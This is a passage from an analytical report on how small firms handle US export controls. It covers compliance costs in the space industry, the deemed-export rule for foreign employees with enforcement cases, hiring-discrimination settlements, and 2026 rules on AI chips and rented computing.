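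A firm can know the export rules and still know too little about its customers. Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller Firms Still ‘Surprisingly Naive’ About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says* reports on a May 2025 event at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Wolf-Christian Paes, a senior fellow there, said that many small and medium-sized firms were naive about who their customers were. He imagined a company that makes a few hundred small jet engines a year and suddenly gets an order for 100 from a stranger. The owner might be too excited to ask questions, especially if the sale needed no license.

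Paes was giving an expert's impression, not survey results. The owner in the example might know every rule and still prefer not to find out where the engines were going, so the example isn't purely about ignorance. Large firms have this problem too. Maria Shagina, another senior fellow, pointed out that large chip companies had left such checks to their distributors.

### What compliance costs a small supplier

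Even an owner who knows the rules has to pay to comply with them. The best figures on compliance costs come from the US space industry, which the government has surveyed twice. For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), BIS sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 companies and business units and got 202 usable replies. The study divided the firms into prime contractors, subcontractors and commodity suppliers, the smallest of the three.

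| | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Commodity suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 2,002 | 718 | 182 |
| Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2006 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Range of that share, 2003–2006 | 0.9–1.5% | 1.9–3.1% | 6.2–8.0% |
| Export-control staff per firm, 2006 | 4.25 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Foreign sales per export-control staff member, 2006 | $16.6 million | $6.4 million | $1.3 million |

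Compliance costs were about seven times as large a share of foreign sales for commodity suppliers as for prime contractors. Staffing may explain the difference. Prime contractors had 11 times as many employees but only three or four times as many people working on export controls, since a company needs somebody who understands the rules however little it exports. Most small companies in the survey had no such person and hired outside experts when they needed them. Across the industry, salaries and outside legal fees made up 64% of the cost of compliance, and training another 17%.

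The gap is more striking because the ITAR, the stricter rules, covered 42% of the commodity suppliers' exports, compared with 87% of the prime contractors' exports.

Suppose our sensor company exports $1.3 million of gravity meters each year. Its $100,000 compliance cost would be about 7.7% of those sales, the same as for the average commodity supplier, and would take two-thirds of its $150,000 profit on them. A company exporting ten times as much, $13 million, would spend about $143,000 on compliance at the prime contractors' rate of 1.1%, which is about 43% more than our company spends.

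These figures support the assumption in the earlier calculation that compliance costs are largely fixed. They may understate the burden on small firms, because a company that gave up exporting has no foreign sales to include in the average. But companies estimated their own costs and had a reason to exaggerate them, since high estimates could help persuade the government to relax the rules. The study also sorted firms by their place in the supply chain instead of by size, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of products they sold.

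The Space Foundation (2019), which promotes the space industry, also reports that smaller companies in its 2007 survey were more likely to feel adverse effects from the ITAR. In 2008, CSIS reached a similar conclusion about lower-tier suppliers, which it said rely on exports to help cover their research costs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). CSIS used a survey of more than 200 companies, probably the same one BIS had run, so its finding may not be independent confirmation.

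### Satellites and the firms that stopped exporting

Satellites are a useful test of whether such costs drive firms out of exporting, because the United States made the rules much stricter at a known time. In 1999, it moved commercial satellites and their parts from the EAR to the ITAR. Makers of ordinary satellite components then had to follow the same regulations as weapons makers.

In the 2007 survey, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR licensing and less than $1 million to EAR licensing. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of ITAR applications, and companies mostly blamed slow processing. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which a company needs before it can share ITAR-controlled know-how with a foreign customer, had grown to more than three months.

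Some companies responded by giving up on foreign customers. About a quarter of both prime contractors and commodity suppliers had considered selling only at home, as had 30% of subcontractors. Sixteen percent of all companies had decided not to apply for licenses in the future. Among companies that changed their business model, the largest mostly reorganized or put more resources into international work, while smaller ones shifted their marketing toward domestic customers.

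The survey also contains evidence that small suppliers as a group had not given up on foreign sales. Commodity suppliers filed 144 ITAR license applications in 2003 and 239 in 2006, an increase of 66%. A few active exporters might account for most of that growth, or more products might have needed licenses.

BIS ran a much larger survey in 2012 and 2013. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) covers 3,780 companies, universities and other organizations. Of these, 995 had used the export control system for space products in the previous four years, including 519 small businesses by the Small Business Administration's definition. The table shows how many of the 3,780 reported each effect of export controls.

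| Reported effect | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting items under the ITAR | 336 |
| Avoided exporting items under the EAR | 201 |
| Saw export controls help create foreign competitors | 128 |
| Changed research and development spending | 100 |
| Abandoned or altered a business line | 83 |
| Moved production or research abroad | 19 |

These numbers do not measure how many firms left the market. "Avoided exporting" could mean turning down one order or giving up foreign customers altogether. Perhaps the closest count is the 118 organizations, about 3% of respondents, that reported harm from export controls but were not using the export control system for space products. Some of them may never have used it. Companies that had left the space industry entirely would not have been in the survey.

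The firms' comments are more informative about why they gave up sales. One small company said that the possible sales weren't worth the effort of understanding the ITAR. A medium-sized company chose not to sell any ITAR items abroad, to avoid the expense and the risk of breaking the rules. Both decisions fit the theory's account of exit, in which a firm gives up sales when complying would cost more than the sales would earn.

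Other firms may have given up sales they could legally have made. A large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite manufacturer. The customer said the magnets were not controlled, but the company could not be sure. Another avoided exporting some EAR items because it did not think it could get approval. It may have been right, since the low denial rate covers only firms that applied, and those with poor prospects may not have applied. Still, some of these companies seem to have been afraid of rules they did not understand. Of the 201 that avoided EAR exports, 27 mentioned the ITAR in their explanation, and BIS thought some did not know the difference between the two.

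Technology can still go abroad when a firm leaves the market. One very small company said that it had trouble selling its thrusters abroad, so European and Japanese firms were licensing the technology to build their own versions. Another respondent licensed its intellectual property overseas to stay in business, knowing that this would create competitors. One very large company instead set up research facilities abroad to look into developing products outside the ITAR, an option that a firm of 30 people would struggle to afford.

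Foreign companies also began to advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning that customers could buy and resell them without asking the State Department. In 2007, between 31% and 44% of companies in each tier reported an effect on their business. Some said that the European Space Agency was funding the development of products to replace American ones. In the later survey, one small company reported that foreign prime contractors had asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids. Another respondent said that some customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier.

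The amount of business the United States lost because of the rules is much harder to estimate. Its share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Many executives blamed the ITAR, but there were other possible causes. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, while American support came indirectly through military and civilian programs. European companies had introduced three new basic satellite models in five years, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. Demand for satellites had also fallen, and many countries preferred to buy from their own companies. American firms ranked that preference as the biggest barrier to foreign sales after export controls.

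The estimates of lost sales vary widely.

| Source | Period | Estimated loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the 2007 survey | 2003–2006 | $588 million |
| Organizations in the 2014 survey | 2009–2012 | $250–500 million |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | About $2 billion |

The last figure comes from SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), which gives a total of $21 billion for satellite manufacturers. The association represents companies that wanted looser controls, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. The total may also include customers who never approached an American company, whereas the 2007 survey left out lost market opportunities. According to SpaceNews, over 70% of respondents to the association's own survey had lost sales because of export controls, compared with 35% of the export control users that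 BIS surveyed. BIS's figure is probably more accurate for the industry as a whole, because firms had to answer its survey even if they had no complaint.

Even the government's estimates depend on companies guessing what they would have sold under different rules. These estimates can't show that the ITAR caused most of the fall in market share, and $588 million was only about 1% of the US space industry's annual revenue. But the losses could matter a lot to individual small suppliers. In the 2014 survey, 226 organizations each estimated that they had lost less than $2 million in sales over four years, and for our sensor company a loss of that size could easily exceed a year's exports.

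In May 2014, BIS published regulations that moved most commercial satellites and their parts back under its own control, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014). This should have helped companies that understood the difference between the two sets of rules more than those that saw all export controls as one system and avoided exporting altogether. To find out whether the reform brought companies back, a researcher would have to ask those that had stopped exporting whether they had started again.

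### Less outreach, more telephone calls

If ignorance and uncertainty cause much of the trouble, official advice could help. BIS has trained exporters for years, but in 2025 it began reducing its contact with companies. At a meeting that March, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler urged staff to cut down on conversations with companies and announced plans for much tougher enforcement against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025).

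The change showed at the meetings of BIS's technical advisory committees, where the public could listen to officials and ask questions. As recently as June 2025, the public sessions had lasted for hours. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that by September the last five had each lasted less than a minute, one of them 36 seconds, with every caller muted. A lawyer with semiconductor industry clients said that BIS used to answer calls and emails eventually, but that there was now "radio silence".

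Small exporters may not have lost much when these sessions shrank, since few have staff with time to follow an advisory committee. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, also doubted whether BIS acted on what it heard there. But a former official remembered two freight forwarders who dialed in with helpful suggestions that the committee's members might not have made.

BIS's seminars are more relevant to a company like ours. In April 2025, BIS was advertising two-day courses on export controls in Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa, with another planned for Minneapolis. In November, its events page showed only the notice "events coming soon". This does not prove that BIS canceled any courses, because the page doesn't list routine courses after they have taken place. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn could also explain the empty calendar.

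By November 2026, Powers and other experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia had concluded that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Miller & Chevalier also found that BIS's public engagement had decreased and attributed this partly to staff turnover and the shutdown.

BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. This increase can be consistent with lawyers' complaints of silence. An exporter who can't attend a seminar or question an official at a public meeting may telephone instead. Higher penalties could also prompt more inquiries. Shagina, at the London event, said that American companies were contacting the agencies themselves because they knew large fines were coming. The lawyers who complained were often asking about China policy or pending licenses, which are harder to deal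 with than a routine question about a form. And the fiscal year began in October 2024, so almost half of it had passed before Kessler told staff to talk to companies less.

The law requires BIS to tell Congress each year how it has helped exporters, including what it has done specifically for small and medium-sized businesses. In its answer for fiscal 2025, BIS mentioned the inquiries and said that licensing officers had worked directly with companies, but it did not describe anything it had done specifically for small businesses.

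BIS also reported an average license processing time of 62 days in 2025, only two days longer than in 2024. That average is shorter than the delays companies describe, but it covers only applications that BIS had finished processing. Export Compliance Daily reported a "very substantial backlog" in September 2025. If our sensor company's application were in that backlog, its wait would not count toward the average until BIS made a decision.

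Small exporters can still find training elsewhere in the government. In spring 2026, the International Trade Administration's *Export Compliance Essentials* offered seven webinars at $25 each, or $175 for the entire course, which is much less than a lawyer would charge. The topics included the basics of BIS and the ITAR, license exceptions, voluntary disclosures, and the risks of AI and other exports that never pass through a port. But someone at the company must first realize that the course is worth taking, and the Swiss results suggest that this person should be the owner or a senior manager.

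### Ignorance, cost or calculation

These surveys give some idea of how much noncompliance better information could prevent. In the Swiss sample, 39% of exposed firms with low awareness had no compliance measures, compared with 19% of those with high awareness. If high awareness was as common among exposed firms as in the whole sample, about a third of exposed firms had no measures, and about five in six of those had low awareness. If every manager had known the rules, and knowledge had the effect that the comparison suggests, the share without measures would have dropped from a third to 19%, so ignorance would explain a little under half of the cases where firms had no measures.

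This is a rough estimate, and a firm without compliance measures may still follow the rules. The estimate could be too high if managers learned the rules mainly through their firms' large compliance programs, or too low if even the high-awareness managers had gaps in their knowledge. Even so, it leaves much to be explained by other factors, since nearly one in five exposed firms with well-informed managers had no measures. Some may have relied on the owner's judgment, and others may have thought that a program cost too much or that nobody would check.

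Cost seems to matter most when firms decide whether to export at all. Compliance costs were up to 8% of small space suppliers' foreign sales, and many respondents to the later survey said they had avoided controlled exports, which is legal.

Ignorance and cost are hard to separate. Much of what a small firm spends on compliance goes toward learning the rules, through legal advice, training and staff time spent reading regulations. The company that turned down the magnet order didn't know whether it needed a license, and finding out would have cost money. A quick, free answer from BIS might have saved the sale. More information wouldn't help a company that already understands the ITAR but can't wait three months for approval, because what it needs is a faster process.

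Deliberate violations hardly appear in any of these surveys, but the surveys were unlikely to find them. The Swiss survey covered compliance measures, not violations. BIS, which also investigates violations, conducted both space industry surveys. A company might readily tell BIS that export controls had cost it $2 million in sales, but it would be much less likely to mention shipping goods in violation of them.

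The published cases show that some small firms weigh whether to comply, as Luminultra apparently did with its Iranian order. The surveys suggest that firms like Coastal, which said it had not known it needed a license, are considerably more common, since most managers in the Swiss sample did poorly on a short quiz about the rules. But one company that knowingly supplies a weapons program can do more damage than hundreds that fill in the wrong code, and better training would not stop that company.

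## Studies of the deemed-export rule: controlling what foreign employees may see

When a foreign engineer at our sensor company opens a drawing on the shared drive, that can count as an export, just as shipping a gravity meter does. But a freight agent handles the shipment and somebody usually files export data, while nobody outside the company needs to know that the engineer opened the drawing. The deemed-export rule also covers companies that have never sold anything abroad, whose managers may never have had a reason to learn about export controls.

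### How the rule works inside a small company

If the sensor company's drawings fall under the EAR, it could probably show them to the Iranian-born Canadian engineer described earlier, since most exports to Canada need no license. If they fall under the ITAR, the engineer's Iranian citizenship also counts, and DDTC's policy is to refuse licenses for Iran. The company therefore has to find out which regulations cover the meter before it shows the engineer anything.

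The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) argued that looking only at a person's latest citizenship made the EAR too easy to get around. It recommended requiring a license whenever a foreign employee was born in a country for which the technology is controlled. BIS asked for public comments on this and another change, received 311, and dropped both in 2006. According to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), BIS reasoned that a person's chosen citizenship is better evidence of their ties than their birthplace. The Commerce Secretary had set up this committee of former officials, executives and academics to review the whole rule.

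The other proposed change concerned what a foreign employee may learn about using controlled equipment. The EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. BIS takes the "and" literally, so information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities. A foreign engineer can read the operating instructions for a controlled machine tool without a license. The inspector general objected that hardly any employee does all six jobs. The advisory committee pointed out that two colleagues could learn three each and share what they knew. The six-part test does not apply to technology for developing or producing an item, such as drawings for making the gravity meter.

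Even a large federal agency struggled with this definition. In 2008, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked whether it needed licenses for foreign scientists in its new high-security laboratories, and Commerce told it to apply. NIH filed 37 applications over 17 months, and Commerce approved 28. A Commerce official then told NIH that it did not need licenses, although the definition had not changed, as GAO reported in 2011.

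The EAR excludes published material, university courses listed in a catalog, and the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish. GAO's 2002 review gives the example of a Chinese graduate student who does research for publication at a US university. The university needs no license for this, but a company that hires the same student to develop a product and keeps the results secret may need one. A professor's start-up can therefore come to need a license even if the same people keep working in the same lab.

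A company that needs a license sends BIS the employee's résumé, visa type and publications. If BIS approves the application, it nearly always attaches conditions, such as barring the employee from technical data on advanced microprocessors. The company must also write security procedures, often called a technology control plan. The sensor company might have to move its production drawings to a folder that only listed users can open, lock the room where staff assemble the meters, and tell everyone what they may not discuss with the new engineer, a rule that would be difficult to follow in a company of 30 people who eat lunch together.

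Since 2011, the government has also used Form I-129, which employers file to sponsor workers for H-1B and certain other visas, to ask about export controls. The employer must certify that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR, and that either it needs no license to release the technology the worker will see, or it needs a license and will prevent access until it has one.

This form probably does more than any seminar to make companies that don't export aware of the rule. But a manager can tick the first box without reading either set of regulations, in which case the company complies only on paper. When GAO examined the new form, the immigration service could not track the answers electronically. Commerce thought a false certification would rarely prove a willful export violation, though it could support a charge of making a false statement.

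### How few companies apply

Employers filed about 900 deemed-export applications a year in the mid-2000s, and Commerce rejected fewer than 1% of them. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee reported that three companies filed 54% of the recent applications. All other companies, universities and laboratories in the country therefore filed roughly 410 a year combined, at about the time FBI officials counted close to 500 biotechnology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

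Very few applications came from companies like ours. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that only three of the 846 applications in fiscal 2003 concerned lasers and sensors, the category that includes gravity meters. US counterintelligence officials listed lasers and sensors among the technologies that foreign collectors most often targeted.

To see how many releases might be unlicensed, GAO compared Commerce's licensing records with approvals of H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists temporarily. It counted only people from 13 "countries of concern" who worked in engineering, computing, or the physical or life sciences. The table also includes the advisory committee's count of applications, which covers all countries.

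| Fiscal year | License applications, all countries | People covered by licenses, 13 countries | H-1B approvals, 13 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 995 | 655 | 165,804 |
| 2005 | 707 | 375 | 156,969 |
| 2006 | 865 | 452 | 185,243 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 556 | 204,095 |
| 2008 | Not given | 572 | 193,821 |
| 2009 | Not given | 568 | 142,758 |

Over the six years, licenses covered 3,178 people, compared with about 1.05 million visa approvals, or one person for every 330 approvals. This ratio is less alarming than it looks because most programmers and engineers never work with controlled technology, and GAO acknowledged that many visa holders need no license. The visa figures are also well above the annual cap on new H-1B workers at private companies, so they probably include renewals and count some people more than once.

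One country, which GAO did not name, had 78% of the approvals but only 444 people covered by licenses. It was almost certainly India, whose citizens could see some controlled technology under a license exception. Without that country, licenses covered 2,734 people against about 230,000 approvals, or one person for every 84 approvals. That gap is still large, but only about a quarter of the size of the gap across all countries.

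Commerce defended the low number of licenses by noting that about 0.3% of ordinary exports need one, the same as the ratio of licenses to approved workers in GAO's comparison. GAO replied that there was no reason to expect the two proportions to match. Compliance could have been perfect if 0.3% of the approved workers needed a license, but if 3% did, about nine in ten of them were not covered by one.

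Checking a sample of visa petitions would have narrowed this range. In 2011, GAO recommended that Commerce do this in fields such as electronics and biotechnology, to see whether the employers should have applied for licenses. Commerce agreed but never did so, according to GAO's follow-up. The official studies show that few companies use the licensing system, but not how many break the rule.

### How officials looked for violations

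For its 2002 review, GAO interviewed 11 firms with deemed-export licenses, 15 firms that employed foreign nationals without one, and agents from all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices. At some of the firms it visited, officials were not fully aware that they might need to apply for a license. In fiscal 2001, Commerce screened about 54,000 visa applications for leads and referred 160 cases to its field offices. It had no system for tracking the results, but it could identify three cases that led to warning letters.

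By fiscal 2009, Commerce was screening only 150 visa applications a year, and referred one of them to a field office. It told GAO that following up tips and intelligence led to better investigations than searching a huge database, but gave no documents to support this. It also did not screen people already in the country who changed to an H-1B visa, such as foreign students taking their first job. About 361,000 people applied for this change between fiscal 2004 and 2009.

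Officials did little to check on licensed companies either. In 2002, Commerce officials told GAO that the licensing system relies on companies being honest, and that their staff could not tell whether a semiconductor's features were smaller than a license allowed or monitor conversations between coworkers. Commerce started a program to check whether companies followed their license conditions in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

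For the 2011 review, GAO visited Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco and spoke to 33 companies, universities and other organizations. Most of them, and officials from three enforcement agencies, thought that many small and midsize companies did not know about the rule. GAO chose the organizations by judgment rather than at random, so their answers cannot be used to estimate what share of companies were unaware. But the officials admitted that their outreach mostly went to larger companies, universities and defense contractors. Commerce had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008 but reached about 11% of them.

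The situation has probably improved since then. GAO later reported that Commerce had taken steps to improve outreach, monitor license conditions and screen immigration data. But GAO warned that Commerce might be contacting the wrong companies because it had not assessed where the risks lay.

From fiscal 2004 through 2009, Commerce fined only 14 companies for violations, for a total of about $2.3 million, or $164,000 each on average. Suppose that 1,000 companies a year released technology without a license they needed. Each would have faced about a 0.2% chance of a fine in any year, for an expected cost of less than $400, which might pay for an hour with a trade lawyer. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but even with only 100 such companies, the expected cost would be less than $4,000 a year. An owner who compared only the expected fine with the cost of complying would not apply for a license.

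### What happened at four companies

One small defense contractor in the 2004 review closely resembles our sensor company. It was developing pressure and magnetic field sensors for a missile system, and a South African employee worked on two of its contracts. Defense Department experts concluded that the technology in both would need a license for South Africa. The first contract did not mention export controls, and the second cited the law on arms exports but not the one on dual-use items. The contractor told auditors that it had relied on the contracts to identify controlled technology, so it had never applied for a license, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

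The company seems to have violated the rule unknowingly, and the violation came to light because auditors happened to visit. Adding a sentence to each contract might have helped, but a larger fine would not have, because the company thought its customer would tell it about any restrictions.

Intevac, a California company that makes equipment for producing hard disks, gave a Russian employee access to controlled drawings and other production technology without a license. After it realized that it needed one, it applied but did not stop further releases while it waited. In 2014, it agreed to pay BIS $115,000. A company that learns about the rule late may find it hard to obey, because taking drawings away from an engineer who is already part of a project can halt the work.

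DDTC brought a similar case in 2016 against Microwave Engineering Corporation, a small Massachusetts company that had released ITAR technical data to a Chinese employee. The penalty was $100,000.

The violation at Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Tennessee company that grew out of university research, was more deliberate. The company had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling drones in flight. J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who worked on the project, gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to the project's technical data, although a university export-control officer had warned him about the rules. In 2008, the company pleaded guilty to illegal exports and a jury convicted Roth. He received a four-year prison sentence, while the company was fined only $25,000.

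That trial was unusual. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported the year before, knew of only one deemed-export violation that had ever gone to trial. Prosecutors could use the officer's warning to show that Roth knew the rules. At a start-up with no such officer, nobody would have given that warning, and prosecutors would have found it much harder to prove a willful violation.

### Refusing applicants to be safe

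A company can also avoid the problem by hiring only US citizens, but this is often illegal. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. The deemed-export rule does not restrict any of these people, and it takes its definition of exempt refugees and others from the same section of the act. A job advertisement that requires citizenship "because of export controls" therefore usually excludes people who could have seen the company's drawings without a license.

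The best-known settlement involves General Motors, which agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000. According to the Justice Department, the company had merged its export-control checks with its checks that new employees could work in the United States. As a result, it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, which neither set of rules calls for. The department advises employers to keep the two processes separate.

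Other employers misread the rules more directly. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 after limiting some jobs to citizens and permanent residents, which shut out refugees and people granted asylum. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 because it kept noncitizens and dual citizens off a project involving ITAR data. The manager of a 30-person company could easily make the same mistake, since even an international law firm did. The department also sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying, but moved to drop the case in 2025.

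These are all large employers, and they probably make up a small part of the problem. A large company advertises hundreds of jobs, so somebody is likely to notice an unlawful requirement and complain. A small company may fill two engineering posts a year and not call the applicant with the foreign degree. The settlements also leave out most applicants who would need a visa, because the ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect them. Our sensor company could generally turn down such an engineer to avoid applying for a license, but rejecting someone for being born in Iran could still be illegal national-origin discrimination.

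Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported in 2008 that tighter enforcement after September 11, 2001, had complicated industry's hiring of foreign-born scientists and engineers. The official reviews did not measure how many people lost jobs this way. A researcher could try to measure this by comparing hiring at similar companies before and after BIS added a technology to the control list, to see whether those that used it began hiring fewer people from the affected countries. But small companies that hire few engineers would provide little data, and a fall in hiring would not show whether a company could not get a license or never needed one.

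Between 2004 and 2007, Commerce approved more than 85% of license applications and returned most of the others because they were incomplete or unnecessary. It took an average of about 40 days to process one, not counting time when the application was on hold. A small company that needs an engineer immediately may hire someone else before Commerce decides.

### Whether the rule protects anything

The rule is meant to keep foreign employees from carrying knowledge of controlled technology abroad. A US company can sue a former engineer for taking trade secrets, and taking controlled technology abroad is itself an export, but US officials can do little once the engineer has gone home. Supporters therefore argue that the only practical time to control the knowledge is before the employee learns it.

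The Deemed Export Advisory Committee thought the deemed-export rule was no longer effective. It argued that most scientific and technical knowledge would reach an adversary from some other country even if US controls worked perfectly, and that no other member of the main international export-control groups had such a rule. It also thought US research would barely function without foreign-born scientists. The committee wanted "high walls" around a few technologies with serious military uses, and easier treatment for companies that had earned the government's trust.

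The committee included the chief executive of Applied Materials, a large chip-equipment maker with an obvious interest in lighter rules, but also a former deputy director of the CIA. Its plan combined deregulation with a closer look at each foreign employee's loyalties, taking into account their birthplace and where they had lived.

The rule also has some strange gaps. It does not restrict what an employer may show a permanent resident, even one who travels back and forth to their home country. US citizens are also exempt, yet the committee found that most export-violation cases it knew of involved citizens. Since most people who work with controlled technology in the United States are presumably citizens, this does not show that a foreign employee is less likely to pass on what they learn.

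The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General looked at the same gaps and wanted BIS to close them. Between fiscal 2000 and mid-2003, BIS approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi employees, despite a general policy of denying exports to both countries. Officials said that sharing technology with an Iranian in the United States was different from sending it to Iran, if nobody knew or intended that it would go there. The inspector general replied that it still counted as an export to Iran under the rule. If BIS usually approves even these applications, the license conditions must provide most of the protection. Defense officials considered the conditions essential, but Commerce was not visiting companies to check that they were being met.

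There is also evidence that the threat is real. Intelligence officials told Congress that some countries ran organized programs that used their citizens working or studying in the United States to obtain controlled technology. An earlier GAO review cites a government intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". Supporters could also use one of the committee's own points to defend the rule. The committee noted that technical knowledge goes out of date very quickly, and that products less than a year old brought in 90% of Intel's revenue. If a design is worth stealing for only a year or two, keeping an employee away from it for that long may protect most of its value.

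This argument is strongest for a specific production method that few people outside the company know. It is much weaker for general skill, because no technology control plan can stop an engineer from acquiring it by working with good colleagues. The sensor company could reasonably withhold the drawings for the part that makes its gravity meter accurate, but an engineer who worked there for five years would still learn a great deal about making sensors.

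Neither side could cite a measured benefit, and business groups also disliked the proposed replacement. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC 2008) reported that it and 11 other organizations had questioned whether the committee's recommendations were practical.

### What small companies do when nobody checks

Some companies comply even though officials rarely inspect them. The few that filed most of the license applications were probably large electronics or computer companies, since those fields dominated the licensing data. They dealt with BIS repeatedly, had staff who knew the forms, and held other export licenses they could lose. As responsive regulation theory would predict, this gave them reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the chance of an inspection, whereas a start-up that sells only in the United States has none of these advantages or incentives.

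Commerce officials hoped that companies would protect sensitive technology out of self-interest, because they do not want to lose their secrets. But a company's interest differs from the government's. The owner of our sensor company has everyone sign a confidentiality agreement to keep the gravity meter's design from competitors, but also wants the new engineer to improve the design and so has to show them the drawings. Commerce's enforcement staff told GAO that many small and midsize employers had no mechanisms for protecting sensitive technology.

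The most likely result is a mix of unknowing violations, compliance only on paper, and some refusals to hire. A company that has never heard of the rule shares the drawings with its foreign employees. If a company learns of the rule from the visa form, its lawyer may ask whether the work is "export controlled", and a manager who associates that phrase with weapons will say no. A more anxious owner may decide to interview only citizens. BIS receives no license application in any of these cases, nor from a company that checked the control list properly and found that its technology was not on it.

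More frequent inspections would affect these companies differently. The first might start complying as soon as an inspector explained the rule. The second would have to classify its technology properly before signing the form. The third could become more reluctant to hire foreigners, unless the inspector also explained who is exempt and how often BIS grants a license.

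## AI chips and rented computing: how firms have responded so far

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting them in a data center in Malaysia, and until November 2026 US export rules generally did not stop this. The chips themselves should be easier to control than production drawings, which can leave a company without anyone outside noticing. Chips are physical goods, Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some of the companies that sell and rent out these chips are no bigger than our sensor maker, and the owners of several small resellers have ended up in court.

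### Who needs a license

Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Before exporting either, a firm has to check where the goods are going, where the buyer has its headquarters and, since November, who the buyer will allow to use them.

A firm needs a license to send these items to China and many other countries that raise security concerns for the United States. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales in those five countries to qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.

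Since November 2023, a firm has needed a license to sell these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this headquarters test applies wherever the buyer itself is located. For example, a server for the Singapore office of a Shanghai company needed a license long before BIS added Singapore to the list.

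Exporters had some reason to think this test had lapsed. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and some model weights, which also moved the headquarters test to a different part of the EAR. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS then received questions about whether the older test still applied. BIS confirmed that it did only on May 31, 2026, when it published guidance. A small exporter that took the 2025 announcement to mean the test had lapsed may have broken the law in the meantime. The guidance pointed exporters to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure and told genuine data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

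In January, BIS published a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that allows case-by-case licenses to export chips below a set level of performance to China, including Nvidia's H200. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can be at most half of what US customers receive. The recipient must also screen its users to keep prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely. But the rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

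Small chip designers have a different problem. The factories that make and package advanced chips must presume that a chip belongs in the strictest part of 3A090 and is meant for data centers, unless BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer or the factory can rebut the presumption. The November rule narrows the ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A start-up's main export-control task could be persuading its manufacturer that a chip designed for cameras is not meant for data centers.

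The most important change in November concerns rented computing. A firm now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The rule also covers changes of use, so a cloud company that bought chips for European customers may need a license before using them for a Chinese customer, even if it had no part in the original export.

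Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS takes an average of 62 days to process an application, so a company that spends a month preparing one could easily miss the deadline. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, before exporters needed licenses for Singapore and Malaysia, and the new rule will presumably add to the queue.

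Small cloud companies may also find it difficult to get advice on the rule, because BIS officials will have to interpret a text that their agency did not write. According to BIS's press release of November 2026, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

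### What 12 million TPP means for a small cloud company

TPP combines how many calculations a chip can do each second with how precise those calculations are:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Running an AI model consists mostly of these operations. Each one counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives for any of them.

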